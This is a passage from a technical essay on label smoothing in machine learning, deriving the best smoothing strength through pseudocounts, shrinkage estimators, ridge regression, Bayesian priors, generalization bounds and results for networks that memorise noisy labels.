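This is the label-smoothing solution with α = Kc/(n + Kc). With ten classes, ten labels and c = 1, for example, half the total count is imaginary, so α = 0.5. Mourtada traces the version with c = 1 to Laplace, who proposed it for two classes, assuming that all values of the unknown probability were equally likely beforehand.

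Additive smoothing weakens automatically as data accumulate, because the imaginary labels become a smaller share of the total. The best α for squared error behaves in exactly the same way. Substituting V and B² into α* gives

α* = A/(n + A), where A = (1 − Σθ_k²)/(Σθ_k² − 1/K)

The best total pseudocount, Kc, is A, which does not depend on n. In the example, A is 1.25 imaginary labels, or 0.125 per class. The natural quantity to hold constant is therefore the pseudocount, not α. Holding α at 0.1 is equivalent to adding n/9 imaginary labels, which is 1.1 for ten real labels and 111 for a thousand.

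This difference matters for a theorem in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024). An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it by counting what followed them in the training text. Malagutti and colleagues proved that adding the label-smoothing penalty with weight γ to such a model is equivalent to additive smoothing with a pseudocount of γ divided by the number of possible next symbols. Their proof applies the penalty once to each context, regardless of how often it occurs. Ordinary label smoothing applies it at every occurrence, so the equivalent pseudocount grows with the number of occurrences. The two penalties agree for a context seen once, but label smoothing with a fixed α is much stronger for common contexts.

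The same point has a Bayesian version. Huang and colleagues show that optimising the smoothed objective gives the most probable class probabilities, given the label and a prior belief about them. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard way to express a belief about a list of probabilities, and it favours lists close to uniform. They assume the same prior for every input. The objective also includes the prior once per training example, so if a photograph appears 100 times, the prior is counted 100 times, whereas a Bayesian who recognised the photograph would count it once.

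### No pseudocount suits every problem

The best pseudocount depends on θ, which nobody knows in advance, so statisticians have suggested several default values. The table applies them to the ten-class example with ten labels.

| Pseudocount per class (c) | Usual name | Equivalent α | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observed frequencies | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1/K = 0.1 | Perks prior | 0.091 | 0.045 |
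| √n/K = 0.316 | Minimax prior | 0.240 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | Jeffreys prior | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.500 | 0.113 |

Laplace's rule more than doubles the error here. It adds ten imaginary labels spread evenly across the classes, which is too many when one class has a true probability of 0.7. It would be a good choice if the true probabilities were closer to equal.

When θ is unknown, one option is the minimax prior, which makes the worst-case expected error as small as possible. *Distribution Estimation with Side Information* (2026) notes that a pseudocount of √n/K achieves this for squared distance. With this pseudocount, the terms in Σθ_k² cancel, and the expected error is (1 − 1/K)/(1 + √n)² for every possible θ. With ten classes and ten labels, that is 0.052, while the error of the raw frequencies ranges from 0 to 0.090. But the minimax prior smooths too much whenever the labels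 are fairly predictable.

Mourtada gives a similar guarantee for log loss. Whatever the true probabilities, the expected excess loss of Laplace's rule is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)). For ten classes and ten labels, this bound is 0.60, while the actual value in the example is 0.22. Keeping the loss low with near certainty, and not just on average, requires more smoothing. For a guarantee that covers all but a fraction δ of samples, Mourtada's estimator uses a pseudocount of 1 or ln(1/δ)/K, whichever is larger.

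These guarantees protect against distributions that may never arise. In *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, Orlitsky and Suresh observe that adding a constant to every count is nearly minimax optimal yet often performs poorly in practice. Mourtada's explanation is that real distributions tend to have a few common classes and many rare ones, whereas the worst case is close to uniform. In language modelling, where the vocabulary is large and most words are very unlikely at any given position, practitioners long ago replaced Laplace's rule with more elaborate methods.

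Alam (1979), in *Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities*, proved that the observed frequencies are admissible under squared error, which means that no other estimator is at least as accurate for every θ and more accurate for some. Smoothing with any fixed α > 0 is less accurate when one class has probability 1, because the raw frequencies are then exactly right. Whether smoothing improves estimates therefore always depends on which distributions are likely.

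### Estimating the strength from the labels

If α* depends on unknown quantities, one option is to estimate them from the same data. The best-known precedent is the James–Stein estimator of 1961, which estimates several means at once from noisy measurements. It pulls every measurement towards a common point, by an amount that depends on how widely the measurements are spread. With three or more means and normally distributed noise, it has a lower expected squared error than the raw measurements whatever the true means are. Alam's result rules out the same guarantee for class frequencies, but we can still use the data to choose how much to smooth them.

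Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, applied it to frequencies in order to measure associations between genes from very few observations. Their estimate has the same form as the label-smoothing solution, with the strength

α̂ = (1 − Σθ̂_k²) / [(n − 1) Σ_k (θ̂_k − 1/K)²]

The formula estimates V/(V + B²) because, averaged over possible samples, (1 − Σθ̂_k²)/(n − 1) equals V and the squared distance of the observed frequencies from the uniform distribution equals V + B². For the ten labels split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the estimated strength is 0.48/(9 × 0.42) = 0.127, close to the true optimum of 0.111.

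They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 classes and between 10 and 10,000 observations, drawing the true probabilities in four ways. Pseudocounts of 0.5 and 1 did very well when the probabilities were fairly even, but very badly, worse than the raw frequencies, when a handful of classes held almost all the probability. The estimated strength gave a low error in all four cases.

The formula for A explains this pattern. Hausser and Strimmer drew their even probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 and their sparse ones from a Dirichlet with parameter 0.0007. Averaged over such draws, the best pseudocount per class equals the Dirichlet parameter. Laplace's rule was therefore exactly right in the even case, but in the sparse case it added 1,000 imaginary labels when the best number was 0.7.

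Label smoothing can't use this method directly, because the method needs several labels per input. With only one, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero, so the data can't be used to estimate how much annotators would disagree. The estimate can also fail with several labels per input. In the ten-class example, there is about a 3% chance that all ten annotators choose the same class. The estimated strength is then zero, which brings back the infinite log loss.

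### Shrinking towards something better than uniform

The derivation also holds if any fixed target distribution t replaces the uniform one, with B² = Σ_k (θ_k − t_k)². A target closer to the truth has a smaller B², so the best smoothing strength is higher and the remaining error is smaller. In the ten-class example with ten labels, a target with 0.4 on the likely class and the rest spread evenly reduces B² from 0.4 to 0.1. The best strength rises from 0.11 to 0.33, and the error falls from 0.044 to 0.033.

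Malagutti and colleagues found some support for this idea in neural networks. They converted several classical methods for smoothing word counts into penalties for training small Transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the frequencies of words after a given context with their frequencies after a shorter context or none, so its target reflects which words are common. On WikiText-2, a small language-modelling dataset, the perplexity was 147.1 without a penalty, 142.1 with additive smoothing and 137.4 with Jelinek–Mercer. The corresponding BLEU scores for German-to-English translation were 32.9, 33.2 and 33.7.

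But a more informed target did not always help. Two other classical methods that also use shorter contexts, Katz and Kneser–Essen–Ney, did no better than additive smoothing on WikiText-2, even though practitioners long considered Kneser–Essen–Ney the best method for count-based models. Evidently, the ranking of methods for raw counts doesn't fully hold for neural networks.

### Inputs with only one possible label

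If every annotator would give a photograph the same label, Σθ_k² = 1 and V = 0. The observed frequencies then match the true probabilities after a single label, so α* = 0 and smoothing only adds an error of α²(1 − 1/K). Smoothing also increases log loss. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the model puts 0.91 on the only possible class, which gives a loss of 0.094 instead of 0.

A dataset usually contains both clear and ambiguous inputs, but label smoothing applies one strength to all of them. Suppose the ambiguous photograph from the example and a perfectly clear one each have ten labels. Adding up the variances and squared biases of the two photographs gives a best shared strength of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.037, a third of the best strength for the ambiguous photograph alone. This shared strength reduces the total error from 0.050 without smoothing to 0.048, while using the best strength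 for each photograph would reduce it to 0.044.

*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) makes the same objection to uniform smoothing in terms of the Bayes error rate, the share of examples that even the best possible classifier would get wrong because the classes overlap. A single strength adds a large bias in regions where that rate is low and data are plentiful, so the paper considers strengths that vary by region.

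The one-input model predicts no benefit from label smoothing on datasets where nearly every image is unambiguous. Any real improvement on these datasets must come from something the model leaves out. The most obvious omission is that a network uses the same weights for every input.

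## What regularization theory says about a best strength

When a network shares weights across inputs, V/(V + B²) no longer gives the best smoothing strength, because changing α also changes how the model generalizes from one input to another. General theory can still address whether any strength minimizes the test loss, whether that strength lies strictly between 0 and 1, and whether it is unique.

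### Existence

If the expected test loss R(α) of a model trained with strength α is continuous for α from 0 to 1 inclusive, the extreme value theorem guarantees that some α in that range minimizes it. A minimum still exists if the loss is infinite at α = 0, as with raw label frequencies, because that only rules out the endpoint.

Continuity is a mild assumption when the training loss has a single minimum that moves gradually with α. A deep network's training loss has many minima, and a small change in α could make training end at a different one, although averaging over random starting weights smooths out most of these jumps. Negative strengths are a bigger problem because, without weight decay, the training loss has no minimum at any α below 0, so R(α) depends on when training stops.

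### When some smoothing helps

Knowing that a minimum exists is little use to a practitioner, because it could be at α = 0. The other endpoint, α = 1, is easier to rule out. Every prediction there is uniform, so the test loss is ln K, or 2.30 with ten classes, and α = 1 can't be the minimum if any model has a lower test loss.

If R′(0), the slope at α = 0, is negative, a small amount of smoothing lowers the test loss, so the best strength in the range is above 0. If the slope is positive, a small amount raises the test loss, though a larger amount could still lower it.

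The slope has an explicit formula when unsmoothed training ends at a finite minimum with positive curvature. Label smoothing adds αP to the training loss, where P is the average of z_y − z̄ over the training set. Adding a small αP moves the weights by −αH⁻¹∇P, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so

R′(0) = −∇R · H⁻¹∇P

Some smoothing therefore helps if the resulting change in the weights is downhill on the test loss.

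The formula is easier to interpret if smoothing can change only one number, a scale that multiplies all the logits. It then becomes

R′(0) = −(P/h) × average over new examples of (Σ_k f_k z_k − z_y)

where h is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the scale. The bracket is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. With two classes and the same logit gap g on every example, it averages g × (confidence − accuracy). A model that is 99% confident and right 95% of the time has a negative slope (given that P is positive), so it benefits from some smoothing. If it were right 99.5% of the time, a little smoothing would raise its loss.

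This explains why positive smoothing so often helps. Training with one-hot targets and no other penalty sets the average of the bracket to zero on the training set. Overfitting makes the labelled logits lower on new examples than on training examples, so the average is usually positive on new examples. Weight decay leaves the model underconfident on its training data, so the average on new data can have either sign.

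### When there is only one minimum

If R is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, it has only one minimum. The problem of a single photograph with many labels satisfies this condition, because the outputs are linear in α and both squared error and log loss are convex functions of the outputs. In a network, the weights depend on α in a more complicated way, so R need not be convex, and it has two minima for some networks trained on noisy labels. Even a single minimum may be too flat to matter, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

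### The precedent in ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard, who introduced it in 1970, proved that there is always a positive λ that gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than ordinary least squares. The theorem assumes noisy measurements and enough data to determine every coefficient.

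The simplest case is an orthonormal design, in which the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit length. Ridge regression then divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ. With d coefficients, noise variance σ² and true coefficients b_j, the expected squared error is

(dσ² + λ²Σb_j²)/(1 + λ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ* = dσ²/Σb_j². For example, with ten coefficients, a noise variance of 1 and Σb_j² = 40, the best penalty is 0.25, which reduces the error from 10 to 8.

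This is the single-photograph result in another form. Ridge regression removes a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of each coefficient, and at the best λ that fraction equals V/(V + B²), where V = dσ² and B² = Σb_j². The ridge penalty λ corresponds to α/(1 − α), the weight of the label-smoothing penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

For inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give the error of the predictions at the training inputs when the noise is drawn afresh:

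error(λ) = Σ_j [λ²s_j²b_j² + σ²s_j⁴]/(s_j² + λ)²

Here s_j² measures how much the inputs vary along direction j, and b_j is the true coefficient in that direction. Near λ = 0, the squared bias grows from zero as λ², while the variance falls at a rate of 2σ²Σ1/s_j². If there is any noise, the total error therefore falls as λ increases from zero, and some positive penalty is better than none.

The formula does not guarantee a single minimum, however. Considered alone, direction j has its best penalty at σ²/b_j², and a shared λ has to compromise between these values. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

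λ = σ²Σw_j / Σw_jb_j², where w_j = s_j⁴/(s_j² + λ)³

The weights w_j themselves depend on λ, so more than one λ can satisfy the equation.

For example, let σ² = 1 and take one direction with s² = 1 and b² = 2, whose own best penalty is 0.5. Then add one or two directions, each with s² = 1,000 and b² = 0.0001, whose own best penalty is 10,000.

| Penalty (λ) | Error with one added direction | Error with two added directions |
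|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.66 |
| 30 | 2.82 | 3.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.09 | 2.18 |

Both columns have one minimum at a penalty near 0.5 and another near 10,000. The smaller penalty is better with one added direction and the larger is better with two, so this modest change raises the best penalty by a factor of about 20,000.

Such cases seem to matter little in practice. Timmermans and Alvarez compared the penalty their iterative method found with the true optimum in thousands of simulated problems. The two penalties occasionally differed greatly, but the resulting errors never differed by more than 0.01%.

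### When the best ridge penalty is zero or negative

The classical guarantee relies on least squares having no bias at λ = 0. That condition fails for new inputs when the model has more coefficients than training examples. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice, the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, is already shrunk toward zero. A small penalty changes the squared bias in proportion to λ instead of λ², and can raise or lower it.

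Kobak and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best ridge penalty on real data can be negative. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) works out when this happens, in the limit where the numbers of coefficients and examples grow in a fixed ratio. In the paper's results, "signal" means the true coefficients.

| Situation | Best ridge penalty |
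|---|---|
| Fewer coefficients than examples | Never negative |
| More coefficients than examples, signal strongest where inputs vary most, little noise | Negative |
| More coefficients than examples, signal strongest where inputs vary least | Positive, even without noise |
| Inputs or signal equally strong in all directions | Proportional to the noise variance, so never negative |

In the second situation, the best penalty becomes positive once there is enough noise. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes high-dimensional problems where the best penalty is zero or negative even at a moderate signal-to-noise ratio, so this does not require almost noiseless data.

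Negative penalties make sense if something else is already shrinking the coefficients. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) analyses regressions that include irrelevant, purely random inputs. These inputs have nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty of some size λ_w, so the best explicit penalty is

λ* = dσ²/Σb_j² − λ_w

If the problem calls for a total penalty of 0.25 and the irrelevant inputs already supply 0.40, the best explicit penalty is −0.15.

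The same subtraction may apply to label smoothing. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, weight decay has exactly the same effect on the logit gap as an extra amount w of smoothing. If the best total α + w were 0.04 and weight decay supplied w = 0.05, the best α would be −0.01. Training would still have a finite optimum because α + w is positive.

Wu and Xu also considered penalties that vary by direction. The best such penalty weights each direction in inverse proportion to its expected squared coefficient, and their formulas imply that its best strength is never negative. In these models, a negative penalty therefore compensates for a penalty of the wrong shape. Label smoothing also has a fixed shape, since it pulls every output towards the same uniform distribution.

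Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so the 1970 theorem only weakly supports the claim that some positive α must help. Wu and Xu found that zero or negative regularization could be best in certain two-layer networks.

### A prior on every example

The Bayesian reading of label smoothing also gives a formula for α. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, derived it, and Huang and colleagues later adapted their proof for language models. Give each example's output probabilities a Dirichlet prior with parameter β/K + 1 for every class. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this prior is (β/K)Σ_k ln f_k. Adding it to the log-likelihood of the label and changing the sign gives

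−ln f_y − (β/K)Σ_k ln f_k = H(y, f) + βH(u, f)

Dividing by 1 + β doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the right side into the smoothed loss with

α = β/(1 + β), or equivalently β = α/(1 − α)

The usual strength of 0.1 corresponds to β = 1/9.

Label smoothing applies this prior once per training example, so adding data doesn't weaken it. If the best strength falls with more data, as it does for one photograph, the practitioner has to lower β by hand.

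The prior is also a poor justification for any particular α. The derivation gives the most probable f, but expected log loss is lowest at the average of f over the posterior. With ten classes, one label and β = 1/9, the most probable f puts 0.91 on the labelled class, while the average puts 0.18 there. Someone who held this prior and wanted a low test loss would smooth far more heavily than the standard recipe does.

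An average of 0.91 requires a Dirichlet parameter of 1/90 per class, which corresponds to the very different belief that most photographs have one nearly certain class.

Zhang and Sabuncu considered it naive to use one prior for all inputs and proposed taking a separate prior for each input from a previously trained teacher network. As they softened the teacher's predictions more, the test loss of the network trained on them first fell and then rose. This is some evidence that an intermediate strength is best, although for a kind of softening that varies between inputs.

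### A bound on the smoothed loss

Generalization bounds limit how far a model's training loss can be from its expected loss on new data. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, proved one for label smoothing with two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the smoothed training loss and its expected value is, for every model in the class, at most

(2 + |α| − α) · L · ℜ + (1 − α) · Δ · √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

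L measures how quickly the loss changes with the prediction, ℜ is the Rademacher complexity (how well the class of models can fit random labels), Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, and N is the number of training examples. For α between 0 and 1, the complexity term stays at 2Lℜ, while the sampling-error term is proportional to 1 − α and reaches zero at α = 1.

The bound concerns the smoothed loss, which is why it seems to favour as much smoothing as possible. At α = 1 the targets contain no information about the labels, so the smoothed loss is easy to estimate but useless for classification. If the training labels are noisy, the expected loss in the bound also uses noisy labels.

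A bound on the ordinary loss must also allow for the difference between the ordinary and smoothed losses, which can be as large as αΔ/2 with two classes. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, raising α from 0 to 0.1 reduces the sampling-error term from 0.0152Δ to 0.0137Δ but adds 0.05Δ for that difference. At this δ, the total is lowest at α = 0 for any sample of ten or more. Both terms are linear in α, so their sum can't have an interior minimum. This doesn't show that smoothing is harmful, because the 0.05Δ is a worst case and smoothing also changes which model training selects.

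With cross-entropy, L and Δ are also infinite unless the predicted probabilities are bounded away from zero. The bound loosens as α becomes more negative, yet Wei and colleagues recommend negative smoothing when labels are very noisy.

They also measured bias and variance by training networks on CIFAR-10 five times at each of nine smoothing strengths. As positive smoothing increased, variance tended to fall and bias to rise, and at α = 0.9 the variance was close to zero. The trade-off is real, but this measure of bias exaggerates the harm because it compares the average prediction with the one-hot label. At α = 0.9, a model that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would have a bias of 1.66 even if it classified every image correctly.

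### A bound with a single best strength

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for language models in which there is a unique best smoothing strength, strictly inside the range of possible strengths. The paper smooths the model's predictions after training, not the targets, although the result is called "label smoothed" in the main theorem.

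Their bound includes a term CΔ, where Δ is now the largest possible loss on any token. C is roughly the amount of information needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training tokens. The largest loss has no limit if the model can give a token a probability near zero, so they mix each prediction with the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of V tokens:

p_s = (1 − α)p + α/V

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, which limits the largest loss to ln(V/α). In return, mixing can raise the loss on a token by up to −ln(1 − α), because p_s is never less than (1 − α)p. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the two effects:

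−ln(1 − α) + C ln(V/α)

Its derivative is 1/(1 − α) − C/α, which is zero at

α* = C/(1 + C)

The sum is strictly convex and goes to infinity at both ends of the range, so this is the only minimum. Finzi and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound on the cost, which multiplies the answer by V/(V − 1), a negligible change for a large vocabulary.

Their typical case is a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and they round its C to 1/9. The best strength is then exactly 0.1, where the sum is 1.56, compared with 1.72 at α = 0.01 and 1.97 at α = 0.5.

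The match with the standard recipe is a coincidence. With 1,000 tokens per parameter and the same 3 bits per parameter, C and α* would both be about 0.002. For a model with description length ℓ trained on D tokens, C is about ℓ/D and the best strength is about ℓ/(D + ℓ). This has the same form as A/(n + A), the best strength for one photograph with n labels, with ℓ in place of the A imaginary labels and D in place of n.

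The optimum also minimises a loose upper limit on the loss. In the typical case, the limit allows the loss on new text to exceed the training loss by 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), when the training loss is about 2. Finzi and colleagues note that the observed gap between the two losses tends to be extremely small when models see their training data only a few times. Mixing in 10% of the uniform distribution would raise the loss by up to 0.105 nats per token, which could easily be more than the overfitting it guards against.

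## The best strength when a network memorises noisy labels

If a network fits every training label separately, including the wrong ones, the best smoothing strength depends only on the noise rate and the number of classes. Chen and colleagues derived this in 2020 with a few lines of calculus. Unlike most regularization theory, their result gives a specific number.

### Clean test labels

Suppose a fraction a of the training labels is correct, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) notes that the smoothed loss on one input has a single minimum for any α ≥ 0. A network flexible enough to reach this minimum on an input with one label assigns probability p to that label and (1 − p)/(K − 1) to each other class, whether or not the label is correct.

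The next step is to score these predictions against the true classes. Where the training label is right, the true class has probability p and the loss is −ln p. Where the label is wrong, the true class is one of the others, and the loss is −ln[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]. The average is

loss(p) = −a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p) + (1 − a) ln(K − 1)

The last term is zero with two classes and never depends on p. The derivative is −a/p + (1 − a)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = a. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The best target confidence is the share of labels that are right, or in terms of the smoothing strength,

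α* = Kρ/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong, the best p is 0.8 and the best α is 0.22. The usual strength of 0.1 is best when 9% of the labels are wrong.

The table gives the loss for ten classes at several strengths, calculated from the formula.

| Smoothing strength (α) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
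| 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 2.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.55 |

At 20% noise, the standard recipe's loss is only 0.06 higher than the loss at the best strength, so a rough guess at the noise rate is good enough. Smoothing far too little raises the loss much more. A real network's loss at α = 0 is finite, but it grows by about ρ for each unit that training adds to the logit gap. With a gap of 10, it would be 2.0 at 20% noise.

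Szegedy and colleagues interpret the smoothed target as imaginary label noise. At α*, this noise changes labels at the same rate as the real noise. Noisier labels therefore need more smoothing, but Wei and colleagues recommend the opposite, negative smoothing, when labels are very noisy.

### The bias and variance of a memorising network

This optimum is a trade-off between bias and variance. Squared error splits into the two, and log loss has a similar split, which Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, credits to Heskes (1998). The split for log loss uses an averaged prediction, obtained by averaging the network's logits over all the training sets it might have received and converting the result into probabilities. The bias is how far the averaged prediction is from the truth, and the variance is the average KL divergence from the averaged prediction to the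 individual ones.

With two classes, a memorising network has a logit gap of g = ln[p/(1 − p)] in favour of whichever label it received. That label is right with probability a, so the average gap in favour of the true class is (2a − 1)g. At 20% noise, the decomposition gives these values:

| Smoothing strength (α, two classes) | Target confidence (p) | Bias | Variance | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
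| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

With very weak smoothing, nearly all the loss is variance, because the network assigns almost all its probability to a label that could easily have been different. Increasing the smoothing removes most of that variance well before the bias becomes large.

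### Equally noisy test labels

Chen and colleagues consider it more realistic that the test labels contain mistakes too, since the same annotators usually label both sets. Suppose that each test label is wrong with the same probability ρ, independently of the training label. The network's confidence then pays off when the two noisy labels agree, which happens in two ways. Both are right with probability a², and both name the same wrong class with probability (1 − a)²/(K − 1). Repeating the derivation with this agreement rate in place of a gives

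p* = a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1)

As with one photograph and a single label, the best p is the rate at which two annotators agree. This rate is 2a² − 2a + 1 with two classes and approaches a² as the number of classes grows.

In terms of the smoothing strength, the result is neater. If α_c is the best strength for clean test labels, the best strength for noisy ones satisfies

1 − α* = (1 − α_c)²

With ten classes and 20% noise, α* rises from 0.22 to 0.40. At low noise rates, it is almost exactly double.

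In this example, a practitioner who tunes the strength on a validation set as noisy as the training set would choose 0.40. That strength would give a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.94 when measured against the true classes, so it would do no better than the standard strength of 0.1.

### Noise that depends on the class

Annotators confuse some classes more than others. Chen and colleagues describe such noise with a matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that an example of class j receives the label i. They also allow the smoothing to be a matrix S, in which S_ij is the target probability of class i for an example labelled j. Their solution for equally noisy test labels is

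S* = ½ T Tᵗ

where Tᵗ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The factor of ½ must be a mistake, because it contradicts their own two-class result. With two classes and symmetric noise, the diagonal of T Tᵗ is a² + (1 − a)², which is already the right answer, and the formula halves it. If every label is correct, the formula puts 0.5 on the right class and nothing on any other, so the target doesn't even sum to 1. The same factor appears in their simplified version for a single p. Without it, T Tᵗ is correct when the classes are equally common and the noise leaves them so.

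For clean test labels, their matrix solution is S* = T. This is correct if the classes are equally common and annotators confuse each pair equally often in both directions, but it can fail badly for lopsided noise. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, 30% of the cats are labelled "dog", and every dog is labelled correctly. Every "cat" label is then right and needs no smoothing, while 23% of the examples labelled "dog" are cats. Setting S = T instead gives "cat" labels a target of 0.7 and "dog" labels a target of 1, and the target of 1 makes the loss infinite because some examples labelled "dog" are cats. The best target for a label is the mix of true classes among the examples that carry it, which depends on how common each class is as well as on T.

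Chen and colleagues note that when S = T, a memorising network reaches the same loss as with forward loss correction. That method, from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), applies T to the predictions and leaves the targets unchanged.

### Smoothed test labels

The third case is meant for tasks in which people honestly disagree. Chen and colleagues give the example of the spoken sentence "this movie is remarkably fine!", which some listeners take as praise and others as sarcasm. They treat the smoothed target as a prior belief about the label, and so they smooth the test labels with the same p as the training labels. With two classes, the loss is

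loss(p) = −a[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] − (1 − a)[p ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln p]

The first bracket applies when the training and test labels agree and the second when they differ. There is no formula for the best p, but near p = ½ the loss is approximately

ln 2 + (6 − 8a)(p − ½)²

When the clean rate a is below 0.75, this curves upwards, and the higher-order terms make it steeper. The best p is therefore exactly ½ for every clean rate between 0.5 and 0.75, which corresponds to α = 1, where the network learns nothing. Above 0.75 the best p rises quickly, reaching 0.835 (α = 0.33) at a = 0.8. With more classes, Chen and colleagues found an abrupt jump between a useful target and the uniform one.

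Labels that are right 70% of the time are still worth learning from. A network trained on them with p = 0.7 would have a loss of 0.61 against the true classes, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicted ½. The advice to learn nothing from them arises because p changes the test targets as well as the network, so losses at different strengths are not comparable.

Fixing the test targets removes the problem. If they always put t on the test label, the loss is lowest at

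p* = ta + (1 − t)(1 − a)

For t = 0.9 and a = 0.7, this gives p = 0.66, which is strong smoothing but still leaves the network something to learn. Someone who believes that listeners disagree at a certain rate should fix t at that rate and choose p separately.

Chen and colleagues also describe the loss in this case as a trade-off between bias and variance, but they use both words unusually. Their "variance" is the entropy of the smoothed target, which falls to zero as p approaches 1, while the variance of the network's predictions across training sets rises, as the two-class table shows. Their "bias" is the loss term for labels that disagree, not the systematic error that remains after averaging over training sets.

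### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested the first two cases on two ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They changed a chosen share of the training labels to random other classes and trained networks over a grid of clean rates and target confidences. The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) to get as close as possible to a perfect fit. They used no weight decay, which suits the theory because weight decay can act like extra smoothing.

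They then measured the loss on test images with clean labels. It closely matched the formula on both datasets, in absolute size as well as shape. This is a demanding test, because the formula has no adjustable constants. When the test labels were noisy too, measurements at clean rates of 0.5 and 0.95 also agreed well with the second formula.

The paper shows the agreement in plots and does not report the size of the errors. According to the main text, the clean-test formula best predicts where the measured loss on MNIST is lowest. But according to a figure caption in the appendix, the best prediction comes from the formula for smoothed test labels, a case the main experiments leave out. The two formulas differ substantially at high noise rates, so the caption weakens the support for p = a as an exact rule, even if the overall loss surface fits well.

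### From training inputs to new ones

The agreement on test images is surprising because the derivation covers only the training inputs, with their labels corrected. Chen and colleagues defend applying the result to new inputs with a bound based on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. The bound limits how far the error on new data can exceed the error measured on the training inputs. This limit grows with the complexity of the model class and shrinks with the number of examples. They had at least 10,000 examples and took this limit to be very small.

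*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks fitted completely random labels perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1. This makes bounds based on Rademacher complexity trivial, and the same reasoning applies to the VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that bounds based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak.

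A network that memorises its noisy training labels has zero error on them. Nobody can predict which new images an annotator will randomly mislabel, so the network's error on new noisy labels must be at least the noise rate ρ. The bound's extra term must be at least as large as the gap between these two errors, which is at least 0.2 at 20% noise.

The formula needs a different justification. It would hold on new inputs if the network were right on a share a of them and put p on its chosen class each time. There is good evidence that the first condition often holds:

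- Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the training cats as objects. A network that fitted these labels perfectly went on to call about 30% of new cats objects, while other animals were largely unaffected.
- Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on half of a noisy CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half. Its mistakes closely followed the noise matrix T, and its accuracy on noisy labels followed a² + (1 − a)²/(K − 1), the same expression as the best p for noisy test labels.
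- Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found that the clean test error of networks trained to a perfect fit rose roughly one for one with the noise rate. The effect persisted as the training set grew.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how this can happen. It gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, so it repeats wrong labels as often as they occur. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for this classifier and suspect that networks behave in a similarly local way.

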